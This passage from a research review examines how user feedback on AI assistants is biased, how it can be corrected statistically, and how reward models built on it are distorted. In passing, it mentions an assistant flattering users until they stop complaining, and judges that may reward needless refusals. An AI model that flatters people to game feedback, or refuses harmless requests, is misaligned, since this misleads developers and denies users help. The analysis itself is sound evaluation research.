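A larger obstacle is that the approach needs several people to rate the same reply. Ilagan had five users judge each message, and each user labelled about 20 messages. In a conversation log, usually only one person reacts to a reply, and showing private conversations to other users would raise privacy objections. The approach therefore suits paid raters better than implicit feedback.

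Newer work models reliability in comparisons between replies. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table of typical errors for each rater, including how often they call a tie when one reply is better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for suspicious comparisons rather than suspicious raters, which helps with careless clicks. In simulations, it caught 70% of the reversed choices when the better reply was only moderately better and 98% when it was far better, while wrongly flagging about 1% or less of the other comparisons. These results depended on some clean data for tuning.

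### When exaggeration pays

Unlike trolls, strategic users want an assistant that works well for them. A developer might ask five people how much explanation they want with a recipe, from 0 to 10, and use the average. If their true preferences are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 6, the average is 3.2. If the fifth person says 10 instead of 6, the average rises to 4.0, which is closer to what that person wants but further from what the other four want.

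A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Taking the median is strategyproof in this example, because it stays at 3 whether the fifth person says 6 or 10. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies strategic misreporting in models trained on many people's comparisons and proves three relevant results.

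The existing methods examined are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single strategic person can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. But with $k$ people, any fully strategyproof method can end up with at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction, which is a fifth for five people and 0.1% for 1,000.

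The proof of the last result builds on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. That voter may choose something everybody else hates, and the two options may both be useless to everyone. But this is a worst case over all possible sets of preferences, and people who want roughly the same things from an assistant would lose far less.

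Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median of these estimates for each feature of a reply, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. It assumes the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for language because a reply can't be both very short and very detailed. It also needs a lot of data from each person, but most users of an assistant never react. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Doubling the number of people also requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep part of the loss in quality from growing.

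Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that simpler rules can remove the incentive to give strategic feedback if they ignore how strongly people feel. One is to count only which of two replies each person prefers. Another is to pick a person at random for each request and give the answer that person would like.

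A rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores genuinely strong preferences. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer recipes without allergy warnings and ten people badly need them. A majority vote drops the warnings, and the harm to the ten far exceeds the convenience to the 90. In theory, the loss from choosing a person at random has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited on four sets of real preferences, including one in which 2,387 people compared replies from language models, because the extreme pattern that would cause unlimited loss didn't occur.

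They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to choosing a rater at random, and becomes strategyproof if people always pick the reply they prefer. But the proof assumes each person's weight is fixed, while users of a real assistant decide how often to react. Although a single thumbs down can't show how strongly a user feels, a strategic user can exaggerate by complaining about everything. Heavy users already have more weight without trying.

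These results describe incentives but don't measure how many people act on them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Few users of a consumer assistant know that, and one person among a billion can hardly expect to change the result. The incentive is more realistic for paid raters, customers of a small product and people who act together.

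### Votes in bulk

Public leaderboards give an idea of how large a group would have to be. Chatbot Arena, the testing site behind much of LMSYS-Chat-1M, ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated dishonest voting on its past data. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving one from fifth to first took 3,127, equal to about 7% of the 47,703 votes it already had. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred well-chosen votes could be enough to improve a model's rank in a record of 1.7 million votes. Both studies were simulations, and the site's operators knew of no real attempt.

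Rankings are sensitive to false feedback because neighbouring models have nearly equal scores. A few hundred false reactions would have little overall effect on a reward model trained on millions, but they could outnumber the honest reactions in a language with few users or on an obscure topic.

Most defences make it harder to take part. Requiring a login makes extra accounts harder to get, and a daily limit forces an attacker to use more of them. However, people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Sites can also compare each account's votes with normal voting and suspend the accounts that look odd. Min and colleagues found that suspending people who kept repeating the same vote removed 80% of the benefit of one simple form of rigging, but attackers who mixed in normal-looking votes were much harder to catch. Discarding votes for unlikely winners reduced the effect of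 rigging but did not stop it, and it would also discard every honest vote for an underdog.

A burst of similar feedback can occur without a campaign. A faulty update can make thousands of people complain about the same thing on the same day, and developers most need to read those complaints. Near-identical messages can also arrive in bulk when nobody is trying to influence a model, as with the viral image template in WildChat. To tell a campaign from a real fault, the developer can look at the replies that drew the complaints and ask unaffected users about similar ones.

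### Do filters remove sincere minorities?

Any filter based on disagreement can also remove people with unusual but sincere views. Suppose each user has labelled ten replies, and the developer removes everyone who disagrees with a model's predictions on more than a chosen number of them. Suppose also that majority users disagree on 10% of replies, a sincere minority on 40% and trolls on 80%.

| Rule | Majority users removed | Minority users removed | Trolls removed |
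|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after 4 or more disagreements | 1% | 62% | 99.9% |
| Remove after 7 or more disagreements | Almost none | 5% | 88% |

The strict rule filters out nearly every troll but also most of the minority, while the lenient rule keeps most of the minority but lets through about one troll in eight. More labels per person would separate the groups better, but few users supply even ten.

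Experiments suggest that filters meant to catch bad feedback can also flag good feedback. In a simulation by Ju and colleagues, only 54% of the examples flagged by the best filter were ones it was supposed to catch. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common spam filters on subjective labelling tasks and found that they worked far better against people who clicked at random than against people who always gave the same answer. Real spammers were often less random than other raters, so the filters could miss them and remove honest people with minority opinions instead.

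*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* explicitly assumes that each comparison has one true answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but on a question such as how formal a reply should be, the method would record people who consistently hold a minority preference as unreliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging people by their own consistency. If someone gives the same answer on another day, with the replies in a different order and the question in different words, their view is probably genuine, even if few people share it. This test can identify careless raters, who contradict themselves, but it can't distinguish a committed troll from someone with a sincere minority view, because both can be consistent. It also requires asking people the same question repeatedly, which doesn't happen in logged conversations.

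Information about people's backgrounds can also help separate real disagreement from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that looks for disagreement shared by members of a group and treats scattered disagreement as noise. In simulations, it recovered most of the correct labels for both the majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data. Accuracy for the minority was still lower, and it fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from none to a quarter of the labels. The public logs lack background information, so a company would have to ask people for it to keep a filter from removing their opinions, and trolls could lie.

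When a reply can be checked for correctness, the developer can do that instead of guessing at the user's motives. On matters of taste, limiting each account's influence may be safer than deciding who is sincere. A limit weakens a prolific troll without excluding anyone, though it does little against a group with many accounts.

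## How wrong is an average of user feedback, and can it be corrected?

Even after a developer filters out all trolling and all complaints unrelated to the replies, the average of the remaining reactions can be badly wrong, because most users never reacted and they may have had a different experience. How wrong the average is, and whether it can be corrected, depends on why those users' reactions are missing.

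### Why feedback is missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when a researcher can safely ignore the process that caused the missing data. Statisticians now use three categories that grew out of this work, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading.

Feedback is missing completely at random if every interaction has the same chance of receiving it. For example, if a server fault deleted a random half of all thumbs ratings, the deleted ratings would be missing completely at random. The developer would have fewer ratings but no reason to expect the lost ones to differ from the rest.

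Feedback is "missing at random" if whether it is missing depends only on things the developer has recorded. Suppose users rate replies about programming more often than replies about cooking, but within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The average then gives programming too much weight. The developer can correct this because the log shows each conversation's topic.

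Feedback is missing not at random if its absence depends on what the feedback would have been. For example, users who ask for a soup recipe might press thumbs down if the soup turns out badly and leave no feedback if it turns out well, with nothing else in the log to show how it turned out. User feedback is almost certainly missing not at random, since some reasons for silence, such as finding an answer only mildly disappointing and not worth a complaint, depend directly on how good the reply was.

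### How large the error gets

The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, which *Nonignorable missing data* uses to relate response rates to what the responders look like. Let $S$ stand for a satisfied user, $D$ for a dissatisfied one and $R$ for a reaction. The share of reactions that come from satisfied users is

$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R)},$$

and the same holds for dissatisfied users with $D$ in place of $S$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(R)$:

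$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(D\mid R)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid D)}.$$

So the odds of satisfaction among people who react equal the true odds times the ratio of the two groups' response rates.

Suppose that 80% of 10,000 interactions satisfied the user, and that satisfied users give a thumbs rating 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time.

| | Interactions | Response rate | Ratings |
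|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied | 2,000 | 4% | 80 thumbs down |

The true odds of a positive opinion are 4 to 1, or 80% positive. Users with positive opinions respond at one eighth the rate of users with negative ones, so the odds among the ratings are 1 to 2, and only 33% of ratings are positive. Even if every rating is honest, the average is 47 percentage points too low.

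More data of the same kind does not help. With a thousand times the traffic, the developer would have 120,000 ratings, and 33% of them would be positive. *Missing data as data* describes a useful measure here, the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen answers that would give an equally accurate average. For the 120 ratings, it is about

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{(0.80-0.33)^2}\approx 0.7,$$

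so asking one user picked at random would be slightly more informative. The 120,000 ratings have the same effective sample size.

Surveys have shown the same problem on a large scale. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of Indian adults in 2021 with official vaccination records. One had a median of 25,000 responses, and even after weighting it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 points. The other, a designed survey with a median of 2,700 responses, was off by 14 points.

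The average can also overstate satisfaction. Where most ratings are positive, as they are on ChatGPT, satisfied users may be more likely to leave one. If they were twice as likely to do so as dissatisfied users, a score of 86% positive would mean that only 75% of users were satisfied.

Comparisons between two versions of an assistant are more reliable than the scores themselves. If the ratio of response rates stays at 1 to 8, it affects both versions equally and cancels out when the developer divides one version's odds by the other's. Suppose a new version raises the share of positive ratings from 33% to 43%. The odds of a positive rating have risen by half, so the true odds of satisfaction have too, from 4 to 6. Satisfaction has therefore risen from 80% to 86%, so the ratings give the right direction but overstate the gain as 10 points instead of 6. The comparison fails if the new version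 changes who reacts, for instance by moving the buttons or by flattering people until they no longer complain.

### Weighting each reaction

A developer who knows the response rates can undo the error with inverse propensity weighting. As when balancing heavy and light users, each reaction counts for one divided by its propensity, or chance of occurring. Each thumbs up therefore stands for 200 interactions and each thumbs down for 25:

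$$\frac{40}{0.005}=8{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{80}{0.04}=2{,}000.$$

That recovers the true 80%, but the estimate isn't very precise, because the 40 and the 80 would vary by chance from month to month. Even if the response rates were known exactly, the margin of error would run from about 73% to 85%.

Wrong rates do more damage. If the developer believes that satisfied users react 1% of the time, the 40 thumbs up stand for only 4,000 interactions, and the estimate falls to 4,000 out of 6,000, or 67%. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, give a general formula for this bias. A case with true propensity $P$ and assumed propensity $\hat P$ loses a share of its weight equal to

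$$1-\frac{P}{\hat P}.$$

Here that share is half. The simplest form of the method divides by the known total of 10,000 interactions and would give 40%. The self-normalised form, which gives the 67%, divides by the sum of the weights instead, and its estimates usually vary less.

In this example, the weights add up to 6,000 but there were 10,000 interactions, so the developer can tell that the pair of rates is wrong. But this check can't identify the right pair, because many pairs would make the weights add up to 10,000.

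### Many true scores fit the same log

The following table gives five situations that would each be expected to produce exactly 40 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down from 10,000 interactions.

| True share satisfied | Response rate, satisfied | Response rate, dissatisfied | Dissatisfied users are more likely to react by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2 |
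| 67% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8 |
| 89% | 0.45% | 7.2% | 16 |

We can conclude from the log only that at least 40 interactions satisfied the user and at least 80 did not, so the true share of satisfying interactions could be anything from 0.4% to 99.2%. This share is non-identifiable because there are two observed numbers and three unknowns (the share itself and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond). No statistical technique can recover it from these two numbers alone.

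Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any model in which the unseen answers affect who responds has a counterpart in which they do not, and that both fit the observed data equally well. In the table, the 33% row is such a counterpart to the 80% row, and the two differ only in what they imply about the silent users.

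The table is still useful. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends "what-if analyses", which test how far a conclusion depends on the assumption about missing data. Suppose a company will release a model only if it satisfies at least 70% of users. Given these ratings, the model meets that threshold only if dissatisfied users are at least 4.7 times as likely to react as satisfied ones. The company can then debate whether that factor is plausible, and perhaps measure it.

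### Weighting by topic

Developers can also try to avoid the problem by post-stratifying by topic instead of by heavy and light users. They weight each topic's average rating by the total number of interactions about that topic, which the log does contain. Suppose 2,000 of the interactions are about programming and 8,000 are about cooking, and that within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to react.

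| | Interactions | Truly satisfied | Response rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2,000 | 50% | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| Cooking | 8,000 | 87.5% | 0.5% | 35 | 5 |

Pooling the ratings gives 75 out of 120, or 63%. Weighting by topic gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%, which is correct.

The method depends on the assumption that satisfaction doesn't affect who reacts within a topic. If dissatisfied users were eight times as likely to react as satisfied ones in both topics, only 11% of the programming ratings and 47% of the cooking ratings would be positive, and the topic-weighted estimate would be 40%. Finer topics help only if they separate satisfied from dissatisfied users, but two equally eager cooks can ask the same question about soup and get different results.

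### A test with simulated feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how well such corrections work. They needed conversations whose true quality they could look up, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 had scored replies from 1 to 10. They sampled 5,000 requests with four replies each. Of these replies, 62.5% scored 7 or more, which they counted as satisfactory.

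Software converted each request into numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar requests into 18 topics. The researchers dropped the 49% of interactions that fell outside any topic, because such scattered requests can't support an estimate of their own. On a live product, that would leave nearly half of the traffic unmeasured, including many of the unusual requests.

They then simulated the users. For each topic, they randomly chose a rate between 2% and 12% at which satisfied users reacted, and made dissatisfied users 1 to 10 times as likely to react, with that factor also chosen at random. Everyone who reacted rated honestly. Feedback covered 16.7% of interactions, far more than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers consider typical of real products.

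Their basic method has two stages. For a topic $c$ with $n_c$ interactions, $m_c$ ratings and $y_c$ positive ratings, it assumes

$$m_c\sim\text{Binomial}(n_c,s_c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_c\sim\text{Binomial}(m_c,q_c).$$

The first stage estimates the topic's response rate $s_c$, and the second estimates the share of satisfied users $q_c$. In each stage, the topics' rates come from a shared Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1. The shared distribution pulls topics with few ratings towards the overall average, so two thumbs down in a tiny topic don't produce an estimate of 0%. The overall score is the average of the $q_c$, weighted by the topics' true sizes.

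This is post-stratification with better handling of small groups, and it makes the same assumption. Other versions drop that assumption and estimate separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Each topic then has three unknowns and two observed numbers, so the result depends on the priors, which are the researchers' beliefs about likely values before fitting the model to data. The table gives the results when the true score was 62.5%.

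| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | | 36 |
| Two-stage model, satisfaction doesn't affect who reacts | 36% | 33–40% | 26 |
| Separate response rates, the same in every topic | 85% | 83–86% | 22 |
| Separate response rates for each topic, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% | 32 |
| Separate response rates for each topic, informative priors | 55% | 38–72% | 8 |

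Only the version with informative priors came close to the truth. Its priors assume, with wide margins, that satisfied users react about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react. The other Bayesian versions missed by 22 to 33 points, and two of them gave narrow intervals far from the truth, which is more misleading than giving wide ones. A standard check of how well a model predicts the observed ratings would not have revealed these errors, because the two-stage model did almost as well on it as the version with informative priors.

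The researchers repeated the test with different limits on how much more likely dissatisfied users were to react.

| Largest possible factor | Error of plain average | Error with informative priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average, but the 25 looks like a misplaced decimal point. When satisfaction had no effect on who reacted, the correction made a nearly accurate average much worse, because the priors assumed a bias that wasn't there.

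In 50 further simulations, the 95% interval from the version with informative priors always contained the true score, but it was typically 40 points wide. An interval that wide can show that a plain average of 26% is too low, but a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. All 50 simulations used a true score of 62.5%, so they don't show how the method would do on an assistant that satisfies 90% of its users.

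### Where the priors come from

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors describe how people use feedback buttons, not how good the assistant is. In the simulation, the priors were also close to the truth, since 7% is exactly the middle of the range from which the satisfied users' response rates came. A real developer has to get the values from another source.

They suggest taking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates per interaction from the product's dashboard and assuming, for this purpose, that half of all interactions are satisfactory. The response rate for satisfied users is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and the factor for dissatisfied users is the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. In the example with 10,000 interactions, this gives a response rate of 0.8% and a factor of 2. These are the values in the table's 50% row, so centring the priors on them amounts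 to guessing that half the users are satisfied.

The researchers reply that the priors are wide enough to allow for this. They show that with twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up, the factor lies between about 0.9 and 4.7 if true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But at 80% satisfaction the factor is 8. In their main example of a real product, the ratings suggested a quality of 34% but the corrected figure was 83%, which is also above the 70% limit.

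That example is also limited evidence for the method because it isn't independent. It comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), an earlier publication by one of the same researchers. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to react as satisfied ones. That is possible, but 83% is itself a corrected figure, and the corrections in the simulation were often far off.

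Morandi and Viswanathan advise developers to vary the priors and see whether the estimate changes, and to compare the estimate with people's judgments of quality in a small set of conversations. If those conversations were drawn at random, the judgments already provide an estimate that needs no priors.

### What recommender systems had already shown

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest songs or films, met this problem much earlier. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 experiment with listeners of a Yahoo internet radio service. The team asked listeners to rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared the results with ratings the same people had volunteered earlier. The random songs got far fewer ratings of four or five stars. About 1,700 of the new ratings were for songs the same person had already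 rated, and these mostly matched the earlier ratings, so the survey itself hadn't made people harsher.

In the accompanying questionnaire, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Among the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, 94% said they would rate a song they loved "very often", compared with 78% for a song they hated and 37% for one they felt neutral about. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommender Systems* that rating was the listeners' only way to influence what the station played, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated. An assistant's thumbs buttons don't give users that kind of influence, so the size of the bias in song ratings can't be assumed to apply to an assistant. The listeners had also volunteered for the study by clicking a link, so they weren't a random sample, although the songs were.

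Whether a correction appears to help can depend on the test data. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) built models in which the chance that a user rates a song depends on the rating they would give it. These models predicted ratings of randomly chosen songs better than standard models did, but were worse at predicting ratings of songs that users had chosen to rate. A developer who tests a model of user satisfaction only on volunteered feedback could therefore reject the better model.

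Schnabel and colleagues brought inverse propensity weighting to this field. To estimate the propensities, they rearranged Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated}\mid \text{rating } r)=\frac{P(r\mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}.$$

Both terms in the numerator come from the log, but $P(r)$, the share of all cases that would get that rating, has to come from a random sample. In the thumbs example, if a random sample showed 80% satisfaction, the estimated propensity for satisfied users would be 33% × 1.2% ÷ 80% = 0.5%, the correct rate. On the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 of the random ratings to estimate $P(r)$, and weighting cut the average squared error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

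They also ran a test with shoppers choosing coats, estimating propensities without a random sample, from recorded characteristics such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in other ways, but a smaller gain would be expected if recorded characteristics explain only part of why people rate.

A random sample large enough to estimate the propensities also gives the average satisfaction directly, but the log has far more cases. Once the developer knows the two response rates, they can weight the logged reactions to answer questions for which the sample is too small, such as how well the assistant handles tax questions in Polish. This requires the rates to be similar for those questions, and they may not be. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) therefore lets propensities depend on several factors at once,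 and Wang and colleagues estimate a propensity for each reply while training a reward model. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) observes that most methods assume the right propensities are available, and lists how to check them as an open problem.

### A second line of defence

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts each user's satisfaction. The developer averages the predictions over all $N$ interactions, then uses the observed reactions to correct them:

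$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } i}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{reacted } i}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted satisfaction, $y_i$ is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and $p_i$ is the propensity. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for every interaction in the example. Each thumbs up adds 0.3 ÷ 0.005 = 60 and each thumbs down subtracts 0.7 ÷ 0.04 = 17.5. The total correction is 40 × 60 − 80 × 17.5 = 1,000. Dividing by the 10,000 interactions gives 0.1, which raises the estimate from 70% to the correct 80%.

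The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the predictions or the propensities are. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this method to the evaluation of AI systems. It has a language model rate replies while playing people of various backgrounds, and combines these ratings with a biased sample of human ones. In simulations based on three datasets, neither source alone gave reliable margins of error, but the combination did.

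The guarantee holds only if reactions are missing at random, given the information the models use. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for every interaction, which is correct on average, but the developer wrongly sets the satisfied users' response rate at 1%. The thumbs up add 40 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 800 and the thumbs down subtract 80 × 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 1,600, so the estimate drops from 80% to 72%. The people who reacted are unhappier than predicted for reasons that are not on record, and the formula treats the gap as an error in the prediction. The correct propensities would have prevented this, but the developer would need a random sample to find them.

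### Asking people who did not volunteer

The direct solution is a random survey, like the one that would show how often speakers of each language react. If the developer picks 400 interactions at random, all 400 users answer, and 80% say they got what they needed, the margin of error is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}\approx 4\ \text{points}.$$

The margin doesn't depend on traffic, so a product with a billion users needs no more answers than one with a million.

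Not everyone will answer, though. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 people, 400 reply and 320 of them are satisfied. If all 600 silent people were dissatisfied, the true share would be 32%, and if all were satisfied it would be 92%. The truth is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 4-point margin is no longer a reliable guide to the error. Asking still helps because it gives the developer a list of the 600 people who didn't answer, which volunteered feedback can't provide.

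The next step is to follow up some of them. The developer could pick 100 of the 600 at random and try much harder to reach them, with a reminder, a shorter question or a small payment. If all 100 answer and 60 are satisfied, the estimate is

$$0.4\times 80\%+0.6\times 60\%=68\%,$$

with a margin of about 6 points. The first 400 answers alone would have overstated satisfaction by 12 points. If 20 of the 100 still don't answer, their silence leaves a range of 12 points open, which is much better than 60. People who are reached late may also have forgotten the conversation, and a payment may make them more polite about it.

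Even if every user responded, the feedback would have the same weakness as all self-reports, since someone who trusted a wrong answer will say they are satisfied. If the question appears too often, people will start dismissing it, and the response rate the developer worked to raise will fall again.

Outside labels avoid the problem of silent users. The developer draws 400 conversations at random and has experts judge the replies, which can expose mistakes that users missed. But annotators, experts included, often can't tell what the user wanted the answer for. Users may also object to strangers reading their chats, and if people with sensitive conversations opt out, the sample is biased again. A language model is cheaper and can read every conversation, but its scores have their own biases. Morandi and Viswanathan treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, but acknowledge that such scores can favour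 long replies and the judging model's own style.

A company that can afford it should ask both the users and the experts about the same 400 conversations. Volunteered feedback is least likely to include the cases where the two groups disagree, when a user was happy with a wrong answer or got a correct one that was no use to them.

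## How do these biases distort a reward model, and which repairs have been tested?

A reward model trained on biased user reactions passes the bias on to the assistant, whereas an average of the same reactions misleads only the people who read it.

Suppose an assistant answers factual questions and makes conversation, and users like 80% of its replies of each kind. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like, because they want to keep the information, but only 5% of the chat replies they like. Nobody copies a reply they dislike. If the developer labels copied replies as good and all others as bad, the shares of "good" factual answers and chat replies are

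$$0.8\times 0.60=48\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 0.05=4\%.$$

A reward model trained on these labels learns that factual answers are twelve times as likely to be good, although users liked both kinds equally.

Like the penalty on languages whose speakers complain more, this error cancels when the developer compares two replies of the same kind. But an assistant can often answer one message in either style. If someone writes that their soup is a disaster and the guests arrive in an hour, one reply might talk it through with them and another might give a numbered list of remedies. The list looks more like the text people copy, so it will tend to score higher, whichever reply the user would prefer. On the Bradley–Terry scale, copy rates of 48% and 4% correspond to scores about 3.1 apart, which implies that people prefer the factual style 96% of the time, when the true figure in this example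 is 50%.

The model can also learn much less from the labels in chat. If satisfaction rose from 80% to 90%, the copy rate would rise by 6 percentage points for factual answers but by only half a point for chat, so the developer could greatly improve the conversation and hardly see it in the data.

### Sorting the replies that nobody copied

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to correct this error. It assumes that users copy a reply only if they like it and are "active", meaning ready to copy a reply they like. These two conditions give four groups, shown here with the numbers from the example.

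| Group | Liked | Active | Copied | Of 1,000 factual answers | Of 1,000 chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 480 | 40 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 320 | 760 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 120 | 10 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 80 | 190 |

The log shows only whether the user copied the reply, so the last three groups look the same. Of the 520 uncopied factual answers, users liked 320, or 62%. Of the 960 uncopied chat replies, they liked 760, or 79%. If $r$ is the probability that a user likes a reply and $t$ the probability that the user is active, then

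$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied})=\frac{r(1-t)}{1-rt}.$$

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks, one to estimate $r$ from the text of the request and reply and the other to estimate $t$. It uses their current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied reply is to belong to each group. The network for $r$ then learns from every reply by minimising

$$-\,w\log r-(1-w)\log(1-r),$$

where $w$ is 1 for a copied reply and the probability above for an uncopied one. With the correct probabilities, an uncopied chat reply counts as 79% good and 21% bad, instead of wholly bad. The average chat reply then counts as 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 80% good, which is the true share.

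The network for $t$ learns in the same way from the probability that the user was active. The method then recalculates the groups with the new estimates and repeats. This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables.

### How well ImplicitRM worked

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of rated replies: HelpSteer (rated for helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They split each set of ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then simulated copying by revealing only some of the likes. The trained models predicted the full ratings of unseen replies. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

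| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied reply as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of five propensity-based methods | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best of nine methods for positive-only or noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternative is small, and on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback another method had a lower average error. Its gain over the plain method is much larger, especially when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, its $R^2$ was about 0.65 higher than the plain method's when one in ten liked replies drew a reaction, and 0.10 higher when nine in ten did.

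The team also used the reward models to train two assistants to be safer, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge their replies to harmful requests. Training Qwen2.5-7B with ImplicitRM instead of the plain method raised the share of safe replies from 84% to 93% on one benchmark and from 77% to 88% on another. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so these scores can't show whether the assistants also began to refuse harmless requests.

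These tests have two weaknesses. All the reactions were simulated, and every liked reply had the same chance of drawing a reaction, whatever the task. The tests therefore left out the difference in reaction rates between factual answers and chat, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

The other weakness appeared when the team set the probability of "positive and passive" to zero. Every uncopied reply then counts as wholly bad, so the objective for $r$ should match the plain method's. Yet this version scored 0.24 on HelpSteer, against 0.12 for the plain method, and 0.68 against 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Something other than the objective, perhaps tuning, seems to account for part of the gain.

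### Can copies separate liking from acting?

Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but a developer doesn't know those probabilities. If users like 80% of factual answers and copy 60% of the ones they like, the copy rate is 48%, the same as if they like 60% and copy 80% of those. Averages of thumbs ratings have the same non-identifiability problem. It is especially clear in ImplicitRM because the two networks have the same design and take the same text as input. If their estimates were swapped, they would fit the log equally well, so the objective doesn't determine which network estimates liking.

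Search engines have to separate a result's relevance from the chance that the user looked at it, because both affect clicks. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) describes the usual approach, which is to model the probability of a click as the product of the two. Relevance depends on the page, while looking depends on things like its position. If the same page appears first on some days and fifth on others, the change in clicks must come from looking.

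An AI company could do something similar by giving a random half of its users a more prominent copy button. Suppose the copy rate for chat replies rose from 4% to 6%. The company would know that users had become 1.5 times as likely to copy a reply they liked, but not whether that chance had risen from 5% to 7.5% or from 50% to 75%. The search-engine approach also assumes that content doesn't affect whether people look, but in the copying example, the kind of request strongly affects whether people copy.

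Other solutions need extra data or assumptions. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) uses a separate record of who was in a position to react to separate that from whether they liked the reply. If a company knew that 5% of chat users were looking for text to paste, a copy rate of 4% would mean that 80% of them liked the reply. The 80% would apply to other users only if they liked the replies equally often.

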